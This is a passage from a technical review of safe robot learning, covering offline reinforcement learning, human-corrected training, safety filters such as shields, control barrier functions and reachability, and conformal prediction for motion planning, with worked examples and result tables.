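| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| Starting model | 20% | 10% |

For these tests, *SafeDojo* adapted to the real robots using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so training required no collisions on the real robots. With only 50 test attempts, the true rate of safe success could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

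The world model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so errors can accumulate over a long task. The contact labels also do not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. In one test the average cost was 0.101, half the budget, but this was estimated inside the world model, and the paper acknowledges that it does not show that the robot meets its constraint in deployment.

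### Learning from recorded data

Recorded demonstrations and old logs provide experience without any new risk. The simplest approach is to imitate them, but the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) points out that imitation alone limits a robot to the quality of its demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a better policy from a fixed set of records.

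Many such methods learn a function Q(s, u) that predicts the future reward after taking action u in state s. In standard Q-learning, the training target for each recorded step is

r + γ · max over u′ of Q(s′, u′),

where s′ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible action, including those that nobody recorded. For these, Q is a guess, and the maximum tends to pick the guesses that are too high. Suppose a warehouse robot's logs contain only speeds up to 1 m/s, and going faster always earned more. The network may extrapolate that 3 m/s next to a wall is excellent. A robot that learned by trial would soon find out otherwise, but an offline learner never gets to try it.

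Offline methods penalize or exclude actions that the data do not contain. Conservative Q-learning lowers the predicted values of these actions, and batch-constrained Q-learning chooses only among actions that a model of the recorded behaviour would produce. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, stress that staying close to the data does not make the resulting policy safe. If the logs come from a reckless driver, the data contain reckless actions, so these methods do not penalize them.

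Lim and colleagues instead begin with a behaviour policy that never leaves the safe set. It may perform poorly, but it must vary its actions enough to gather useful data. It can be a hand-written controller that collects new data, or a network fitted to recordings without unsafe states. Write b(u|s) for the probability that this policy takes action u, with a small amount added so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. The new target is

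r + γτ · ln Σ b(u′|s′) exp(Q(s′, u′)/τ),

and the final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to b(u|s) exp(Q(s, u)/τ). A large τ keeps it close to the behaviour policy.

For example, suppose there are two actions and τ = 1. The behaviour policy brakes (b = 0.99, Q = 5) and never accelerates (b = 0.01 after the adjustment), but the network wrongly predicts a value of 8 for accelerating. Standard Q-learning would use the 8, while the new formula gives about 5.2, so the error hardly spreads to earlier steps. However, the final policy would still accelerate 17% of the time, so keeping data collection inside the safe set is not enough to keep the trained policy there.

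The method has passed only small simulated tests, on a 16-square grid world and a pole balanced on a cart. It learned good policies from mediocre behaviour policies, but when the behaviour policy was poorly estimated from recordings, the learned policy was overly cautious and performed badly. The main difficulty is still that someone has to supply the safe behaviour policy, which may be most of the problem for a robot that steers by camera in a crowded building.

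### Human corrections on a real robot

Learning on hardware used to require a great many trials. QT-Opt, an early system cited in the same review of VLAs, learned to grasp from over 580,000 real attempts. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced training to a few hours per task with a system called HIL-SERL.

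An operator first records examples of success and failure to train a classifier that supplies the reward. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises on its own while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a hand-held controller and afterwards gives control back.

The system keeps demonstrations in one data store and the robot's own experience in another, and copies each correction into both. Every training batch draws half its data from each store, so the relatively few human actions strongly influence training. Because the robot learns by reinforcement learning, it can choose a different action from the human's when that works better.

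The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which gets a similar amount of human help but learns only by imitating it. Each success rate comes from 100 trials without interventions.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
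| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Corrections made a large difference on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. By the end of the training runs that Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of time under human control had fallen to zero.

Luo and colleagues report success, speed and interventions, but no direct measure of safety. The intervention rate is a poor count of dangerous moments because operators also intervene when a robot is harmlessly stuck. A low-level controller limited the motions the policy could command during contact, and the motherboard still worked after the robot had assembled it. This is good evidence that training was gentle, but we can't tell from it how often the operator prevented damage. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a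 true failure rate of up to 3%.

*ReF-HIL* (2026), which also trains a real robot arm with human corrections, evaluates learning by similar measures: autonomous success, human intervention and efficiency.

### Does the risk only move to deployment?

All these methods can postpone the danger rather than remove it. A robot that has its accidents in a simulator, or avoids them with a supervisor's help, may later meet conditions that the simulator or the demonstrators left out. This happened with the race car and the Go1, where ordinary domain randomization stayed within its budget in simulation but exceeded it on the real machines. Skilled demonstrators also rarely produce failures or near misses, and the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress on VLA safety partly to a shortage of such data. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026)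 says that recent human-corrected methods, including those for VLAs, do not explicitly consider whether the policy copes with visual changes.

Learning can continue after deployment. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence that learns from its own attempts at tasks. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and experts take over during some of them. A separate network then uses all the data to estimate which actions brought the robot closer to success, and the VLA learns to distinguish those actions from the rest. Failed attempts stay in the training data, so the robot also learns from its own mistakes.

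This more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The two main measures were again success and tasks completed per hour. An attempt counts as a failure if the robot drops the coffee holder or takes longer than 200 seconds, so the success rate does not separate accidents from delays.

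Continued learning does seem to correct frequent, minor mistakes, such as a badly folded shirt, but it is much less convincing for rare ones. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 hours, a 13-hour run has only about a 1.3% chance of including it, so the robot will probably learn nothing about it until long after the supervisors have left. Amin and colleagues caution that interventions are disruptive and vary in quality, even when experts make them, yet their method labels every correction as a good action.

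A supervisor also has to react in time. Suppose a person needs one second to notice a problem and press the brake. At 2 m/s, the robot travels 2 metres before the person brakes and another metre before it stops, so the supervisor must recognize the danger at least 3 metres from the obstacle. At 4 m/s, the distance is 8 metres. A robot arm slowly inserting memory cards leaves far more time for a correction than a vehicle approaching a glass door.

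## Shields and safety filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter can check every command before it reaches the motors, whereas a human supervisor may need a second to react. The safety argument does not depend on the policy, which can be any neural network, even a badly trained one.

Most filters have the same three parts: a fallback policy that can take over, a monitor that computes a safety margin for the proposed action, and an intervention rule that determines when and how the fallback acts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) takes this structure from the review *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023). For the stopping robot, the fallback could be full braking, and the margin could be the room that would be left after an emergency stop.

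### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues, in which a decision module switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a simpler, verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes. The verified controller need not be able to do the robot's job. In Auto GCAS, an aircraft system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it only performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

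The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. In the 2022 study, the system computes every position the vehicle could reach in the near future and switches if this region touches an obstacle or overlaps the region another vehicle could reach.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design leaves the verified controller in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version returns control to the neural network and retrains it after it has proposed something unsafe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the fallback controller doesn't need to be verified in advance if the system checks its commands while running. In their case study, neural networks provably kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks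 occasionally produced unsafe commands.

### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that a computer calculates from a finite model and a formally written rule. The rule is usually in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In linear temporal logic, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so

G ¬collision

means that a collision never happens, and G(person → X stopped) means that whenever a person is in view, the robot is stationary one step later. The computer translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that remembers whatever the rule depends on. For the second rule, it has to remember whether a person was in view one step ago.

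The model lists the robot's possible states and the probability of each outcome of each action. Suppose the stopping robot's model has time steps of half a second, distances in quarter-metres, and speeds of 0, 1 and 2 m/s. Braking normally lowers the speed by 1 m/s per step, but 5% of the time the wheels slip and the speed stays the same.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action's risk as the probability of breaking the rule if the robot takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible:

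risk(s, u) = Σ P(s′ | s, u) · R(s′),

where R(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state s′. The computer works out all the risks before training starts and allows only actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the list for a robot moving at 2 m/s includes these entries:

| Distance | Risk if it holds its speed | Risk if it brakes | Allowed actions |
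|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.5% | 0.02% | Both |
| 2 m | 9.8% | 0.5% | Braking |
| 1 m | 100% | 9.8% | None |

When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky one, which in this case is braking. A pre-shield gives the policy the list of allowed actions before the policy chooses, while a post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces any action that is not on the list.

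The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the risk calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Risk can therefore build up over a whole run, as it can with any per-step limit.

### Robust shielding and the violation budget

The table also depends on an accurate slip probability. Suppose an engineer estimates it from 20 test stops. If the true value is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the wheels never slip in the tests, and the estimate would then be zero. The shield would let the robot hold its speed at 2 metres, where the real risk is 9.8%.

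*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval for each probability instead of a single estimate. The shield assumes the worst values within the intervals. After 20 stops without a slip, a standard 95% interval for the probability of slipping runs from 0% to about 17%, and after 1,000 its upper end is below 0.4%. In practice the intervals must be wider than these, because they must all contain the true probabilities at once. Data alone also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so someone has to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

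Their shield replaces the fixed threshold with a violation budget, which is the robot's remaining allowed probability of breaking the rule. The shield allows an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets needed afterwards is no higher than the current budget. For example, suppose the budget is 5%, and an action has up to a 10% chance of taking the robot onto a slippery patch where even the best driving leads to a collision 30% of the time. The action uses 3 percentage points of the budget. If the robot misses the patch, it continues with a budget of (5 − 3)/0.9, or about 2.2%, which is too little to take the same risk again.

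Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield keeps its total probability of a violation within the initial budget. This guarantee holds during and after training. They tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair.

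Shields built on single estimates often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the required safety level when given a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields met that level, but with little data they also reduced the reward, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than these measurements are.

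### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) needs no list of states. It is a continuous quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the engineer chooses the positive number α. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the policy always goes as far as this condition permits, h shrinks like e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

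When a proposed action breaks the safety condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this for robots whose state changes at a rate that depends linearly on the action. For these robots, the filter only has to solve a small optimization problem at each control step.

For the stopping robot, h can be the room left after an emergency stop, h = x − v²/(2a). Let u be the acceleration, negative for braking. The distance x shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

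dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Inserting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

If x = 1.5 m, v = 2 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and α = 4, an emergency stop takes 1 m, so h = 0.5 m and the acceleration limit is 2 × (4 × 0.5/2 − 1) = 0 m/s². The robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the measured distance could be 0.3 m too long, the filter must use 1.2 m instead. Then h = 0.2 m and the limit is −1.2 m/s², so the robot must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more.

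The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 2 m/s, the robot may hold its speed until it is 1 + 2/α metres from the obstacle, which is 3 metres for α = 1, 1.5 metres for α = 4 and 1.1 metres for α = 20. A high α wastes less time but needs a fast computer. If the filter runs ten times a second with α = 20, the robot can hold its speed from 1.1 metres to 0.9 metres between two checks, which is too close to stop in time.

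In this example, the required braking never exceeds a while h is positive or zero, so the brakes can always deliver it. Finding such a function is much harder for a complicated robot. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that CBFs do not in general guarantee that the required action is within the motors' limits. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) describes how to build barrier functions for flying, legged and wheeled robots by starting from barrier functions for much simpler models.

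### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set instead of relying on an engineer to find a suitable h. Let g(s) be the current margin, for example the distance to the obstacle, with negative values meaning failure. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible while disturbances w are as bad as possible. In discrete time it satisfies

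V(s) = min{ g(s), max over u, min over w, of V(s′) },

where s′ is the next state. The computer starts with V = g and applies this formula to every state until the values stop changing.

Suppose the stopping robot is 1.5 metres away at 2 m/s, with half-second steps and no disturbances. Full braking takes it to 0.75 metres at 1 m/s, then to a standstill at 0.5 metres. The smallest margin along the way is 0.5 metres, so V = 0.5. If it instead holds its speed for the first half-second, it will be 0.5 metres away and need 1 metre to stop, so V would be −0.5 and the filter has to prevent this. Here V equals x − v²/(2a), the barrier function from the previous example, but the computer found it without anyone deriving a formula.

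The computer must calculate V for every state, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with the grid in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger robots, but the approximation may be wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds.

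The same idea extends to rules about sequences of events. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) computes a value for a whole temporal-logic rule, and its filter intervenes only when the proposed action would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not compute the safe set in advance. At each step it checks whether the robot could still reach safety after the proposed action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' version plans a sequence of H actions, u₀ to u_{H−1}. In its simplest form, the problem is:

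minimize ‖u₀ − u_policy‖² subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ), every sₖ permitted, and s_H in the terminal set.

The terminal set contains states, such as standing still, in which a simple controller is known to keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the optimizer finds no plan at some step, the robot can follow the rest of the previous step's plan. To allow for model errors, the filter predicts a set of possible states at each step, and the whole set must satisfy the constraints.

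Suppose the filter for the stopping robot runs every 0.1 seconds and the policy wants to hold 2 m/s. At 1.3 metres the filter allows this, because the robot will be 1.1 metres away at the next check and can stop in 1 metre. At 1.1 metres the filter has to intervene, and the smallest sufficient correction is to brake at about 1 m/s² for one step, after which the robot has to brake fully. This filter permits more than the barrier function with α = 4, but it intervenes more abruptly.

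Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn the dynamics model during training. The filter predicts the states that would result from following the learned policy for one step and then switching to a simple backup controller, and it draws an uncertainty ellipsoid around each predicted state. The learned policy may act only if every ellipsoid stays within the constraints and the last one lies in the terminal set. In ten simulated tasks, the filter prevented all violations by the end of training, but some occurred earlier, before the model was well calibrated.

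### Reshaping the action space

The methods so far wait for a proposal and then correct it. ATACOM, described by Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that any output leads to a safe action. It writes the constraint as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining room, so that

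k(s) + μ = 0.

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy chooses a direction along the surface, and ATACOM converts that direction into a motor command. The robot satisfies the constraint as long as it stays on the surface.

For example, when a robot that sets its velocity directly is at a distance μ from a flat wall, one version of ATACOM leaves its motion parallel to the wall unchanged and multiplies its motion perpendicular to the wall by m/√(1 + m²), where m = e^(βμ) − 1. With β = 2 per metre, this factor is 0.99 at 1 metre, 0.22 at 10 centimetres and 0 at the wall. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the wall, so the policy can try random actions.

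The same factor also slows the robot when it moves away from the constraint. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the factor only to motion towards the constraint. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, their robots learned faster and usually performed better in the end. Violations were generally as rare as before or rarer, except early in training.

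ATACOM needs a model of the robot's dynamics, differentiable constraints, and a robot with enough freedom of movement to satisfy all the constraints at once. In its main hardware test, a robot arm played air hockey. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones, so Liu and colleagues continued training on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours. They present this as safe exploration on hardware, which earlier work with ATACOM had not attempted.

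### Training with the filter switched on

Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy or also use it during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area. They trained some policies with a predictive filter, safe starting positions and a penalty for each correction, and others without a filter.

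| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, mild correction penalty | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, stronger correction penalty | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

The policies trained without a filter scored lower when one was added, because they kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. This can cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly moves the system toward the constraint and the filter moves it back. Training with the filter made the drone's commands much smoother and reduced the number of steps needed to learn, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

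With the mild penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter and scored only 31 without it. The stronger penalty prevented this drop, but the policy trained with it still violated the constraints when it flew without the filter. The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the optimizer could always find a solution.

They also flew policies trained in a more realistic simulation on a real drone, five times each. Filtered training raised the score by up to 20% compared with training that used neither a filter nor a penalty, but by only 1.5% compared with training that penalized violations.

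Oh et al. proved that a safety filter need not limit what a robot can eventually learn. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so the robot can still learn it. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so no filtered policy can outperform the best safe one.

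The tests used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive around a circle inside walls. A predictive filter prevented all violations in five training runs per task. A filter based on a neural approximation of the safety value allowed some violations, though fewer than constrained policy optimization or an ordinary learner. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one. These tasks suit a predictive filter because the obstacles are fixed and a stationary car is always safe.

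### The price of conservatism

Real filters also block some safe actions, and a very conservative one can stop the robot from doing anything useful. In Goodall and Belardinelli's test on a simulated hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step. The robot earned 1,000 points for not falling and none for hopping forward. The backup controller could guarantee safety only in a small region, and the filter never let the learned policy move the robot out of it.

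In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn that a robot may also oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe set if its filter intervenes as late as possible. Their shield simulates several steps ahead, including its own interventions, so the robot can choose a route that avoids triggering it. They tested this only in simple grid worlds.

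Another remedy is to intervene gradually. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) blends some braking into the policy's command once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) found that in assisted racing, a filter designed around the human driver left the driver more in control and intervened more smoothly than one that acts only at the last moment. For a robot near people, earlier and gentler braking seems worth some lost performance, as long as the robot can still finish its task.

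### When the model or the state estimate is wrong

A filter guarantees safety only if the robot behaves as its model predicts. If the floor allows only 1 m/s² of braking instead of the 2 m/s² in the model, the stopping robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The barrier function with α = 4 still lets it hold that speed until it is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s even if it brakes fully from there.

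It is usually safer to underestimate a robot's capabilities than to overestimate them. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave ATACOM the wrong top speed for the simulated air-hockey arm. The arm generally violated its constraints less often when the assumed speed was too low than when it was too high, but it also hit the puck more slowly. Even with the correct speed, 0.1% of episodes included a violation, mainly because the controller ran at only 50 Hz and did not follow its commands exactly.

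Engineers can add a margin for model error, but the safety proof holds only if the margin covers the worst case. On the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127. Because there were many outliers, they made the practical choice to set the filter's limit at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. Some errors therefore exceeded the limit. Gurriet (2020) describes this as a general problem in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, noting that safety margins on real robots typically come from experience and rules of thumb rather than theory.

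Errors in the state estimate can be just as damaging. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a target among ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to half the robot's top speed. The robot succeeded in 100% of trials when ATACOM received the obstacles' exact velocities, 93% when ATACOM estimated them from noisy positions, and 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. With obstacles up to one and a half times as fast as the robot, the rates were 87%, 58% and 24%, respectively.

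A wrong estimate can also leave the filter with no valid action. If the stopping robot finds at 2 m/s that the obstacle is only 0.8 metres away, the barrier function with α = 4 requires braking at 2.8 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. *Physical AI* therefore lists a fallback for failed optimization among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date state estimates that have justified error bounds. The handover to the fallback can also fail, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that this problem is understudied in research on algorithms.

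Switching to a fallback does not help if the fallback relies on the same faulty information. If a bad camera image corrupts a drone's position estimate, the drone cannot use a landing routine that depends on that estimate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs a fallback that uses only the measurements that remain reliable, and restricts normal flight so that this fallback is always possible. Once the drone is motionless on the ground, it can stay safe without a position estimate. The method still depends on a separate monitor to detect that the camera-based estimate has become unreliable while there is time to land.

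## Conformal prediction: turning scores into error rates

When engineers set a safety filter's margin by rule of thumb, they don't know how often errors will exceed it. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a margin that errors exceed no more often than a chosen rate. It works with any model, even a poor one. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the held-out cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy this assumption.

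### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is higher when a prediction is worse, such as the distance between the predicted and the true position.
2. Compute the score on n held-out cases.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
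4. For a new case, treat every outcome with a score of at most q as possible.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. The new case then has at least a 90% probability of scoring q or lower.

To prove this, we rank the new score together with the 99 calibration scores. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if there are no ties. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 91 or higher, which has probability 10/100. For other values of n and α, the new score stays within the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

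If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the method rules nothing out. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest error in the calibration set.

The score can be something other than a distance. UNISafe, a safety filter for camera-driven robots, applies a conformal threshold to a world model's uncertainty, and KnowNo applies one to the actions a language model proposes.

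### Planning around a pedestrian

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues brought the method into motion planning. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a simple form of it. A prediction model forecasts a pedestrian's position ŷₜ at each time step t, and the score is the largest error at any step:

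s = max over t of ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖,

where yₜ is the true position.

Suppose a robot forecasts the next 3 seconds in 30 steps, and an engineer has recorded 99 crossings. If the 90th smallest score is 0.6 metres, a new pedestrian has at least a 90% probability of staying within 0.6 metres of the forecast for the full 3 seconds. To keep 0.5 metres away from the pedestrian, the robot plans a route that stays at least 1.1 metres from the forecast position at every step. A pedestrian who leaves the 0.6-metre region may still be safe, because they may step away from the robot.

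The guarantee applies only if the planner finds such a route. In a narrow corridor there may be none, and the robot then needs a fallback, such as stopping.

The same calculation can cover errors in the robot's own motion. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures the mismatch between a simple model of the robot and the robot's real movement and tightens the planning constraints by the conformal threshold.

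### Why a trajectory needs a single score

An engineer could instead calibrate each of the 30 steps separately, with a 90% guarantee for each, but this guarantees little about the whole crossing. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability of at least one violation in k steps can be as high as kα, where α is the violation rate allowed at each step. For 30 steps and α = 0.1, kα is 300%, so the bound doesn't limit the probability at all.

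Dividing the error rate among the steps restores the guarantee, but each step then needs an error rate of 0.1/30, or 0.33%. This requires at least 299 recorded crossings, compared with 9 for the single score. Counting every step of every crossing as a separate calibration case doesn't solve this. A pedestrian who turns left unexpectedly produces a run of large errors, so the steps of one crossing are not interchangeable with those of another.

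The single score gives every step the same margin, although forecasts are usually much better half a second ahead than 3 seconds ahead. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, therefore divide each error by a typical error σ for that step before taking the maximum. If σ is 0.2 metres at 1 second and 0.6 metres at 3 seconds, a threshold of 1.5 gives margins of 0.3 and 0.9 metres. The guarantee still covers the whole trajectory, and poorly chosen values of σ only make the regions larger than necessary. Their score also takes the maximum over all the other agents and over every forecast the robot makes as it replans.

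### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for each kind of case. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians are adults who walk straight ahead and 10% are children who dart about. A threshold that covers every adult and no child has 90% coverage. The engineer could calibrate a separate threshold for children, but this requires enough recordings of children and a detector that recognizes them.

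The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer who records 99 unusually predictable crossings will get a threshold that is too low, and will keep using it. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, there is about a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. A slightly higher threshold reduces this risk. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) wanted to be 90% confident that coverage was at least 90%, so they took the 278th smallest score from 300 simulated missions instead of the 271st, which the basic formula would give.

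Even a valid error rate may be too high for the job. If a robot meets 50 pedestrians a day, a 10% error rate allows five of them to leave their predicted regions.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the regions. A bad forecaster gets a valid margin, but one so large that the robot may be unable to move. The choice of score matters too, as Kumar and colleagues showed with simulated robots in buildings. The robots' sensing was imperfect in several ways, including a laser scanner that missed glass 18.8% of the time. One version of the planner used the same conformal margin everywhere. In another, a small network chose a wider margin near obstacles and a narrower one in open space, and a conformal step then corrected its output. The table gives the results for one office.

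| Margin | Success | Path length | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 21.9 m | 18.5 s |
| Fixed | 89.2% | 24.8 m | 21.0 s |
| Learned | 92.8% | 22.8 m | 19.3 s |

The learned margin was safer and faster than the fixed one. However, Kumar and colleagues calibrated it on individual waypoints, so the conformal guarantee does not cover whole paths, and the success rates are measured but not guaranteed.

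### How the robot's own behaviour breaks exchangeability

Calibration data depend on how the robot drove when they were recorded. Adding the conformal margin changes the robot's routes and puts it in situations where the model may be less accurate. People also react to the robot. As Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out, recordings of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with recordings in which the car accelerates. Recalibrating with new recordings changes the margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

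A margin can even make a safe robot unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no people in it. The system has one state variable, x, and is safe as long as x ≥ 0. The model has the controls backwards: it predicts that x changes at rate u, where u is the command, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u.

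The calibration runs start with x between 0 and 1 and apply the constant command u = −0.3 for 2 seconds. In reality this raises x, so every run is safe. The 90% threshold for the model's error is about 1.34. A control barrier function with this margin requires

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x,

which would push x upwards if the model were right. Because the controls are reversed, it pushes x below zero in every run. The larger commands also cause larger model errors, so the error exceeds the threshold every time. Few real models are this wrong, but the example proves that a correctly calculated threshold can have zero coverage once the robot acts on it.

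### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly. In each round, the robot drives with the current margin while the engineer records new interactions. The engineer then computes a new threshold and moves the margin most of the way towards it. The process stops when the margin hardly changes, because the latest data then come from almost the same behaviour the robot will show in use.

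Suppose that when a robot keeps a margin of m metres, 90% of forecast errors are at most 0.4 + 0.5m metres. If the robot starts with no margin and repeatedly adopts the new threshold as its margin, the margins are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres, and they approach 0.8. If the threshold were 0.4 + 1.2m instead, each increase in the margin would require an even larger one, and the margin would never settle. Binny and Dixit proved convergence for cases like the first, where a change in the margin changes the threshold by a smaller amount.

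They tested the method in simulation with two and then three robots on crossing routes. With two robots, only one used a conformal margin, and the target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside it. With three, all used margins and the target was 10%. The single calibration used as many recordings as the four rounds of the iterative version combined. Each cell gives the result for two robots, then for three. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision, and travel times include only successful runs.

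| Method | Collisions | Positions outside the margin | Travel time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% / 35.2% | – | 6.1 s / 8.7 s | 57.0% / 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% / 2.3% | 0.3% / 40.4% | 7.6 s / 11.0 s | 90.5% / 88.5% |
| Iterative | 0.5% / 1.0% | 12.4% / 11.0% | 6.7 s / 13.3 s | 96.5% / 87.5% |
| Iterative, forecaster retrained each round | 1.5% / 0% | 4.1% / 7.1% | 6.8 s / 11.9 s | 97.0% / 97.0% |

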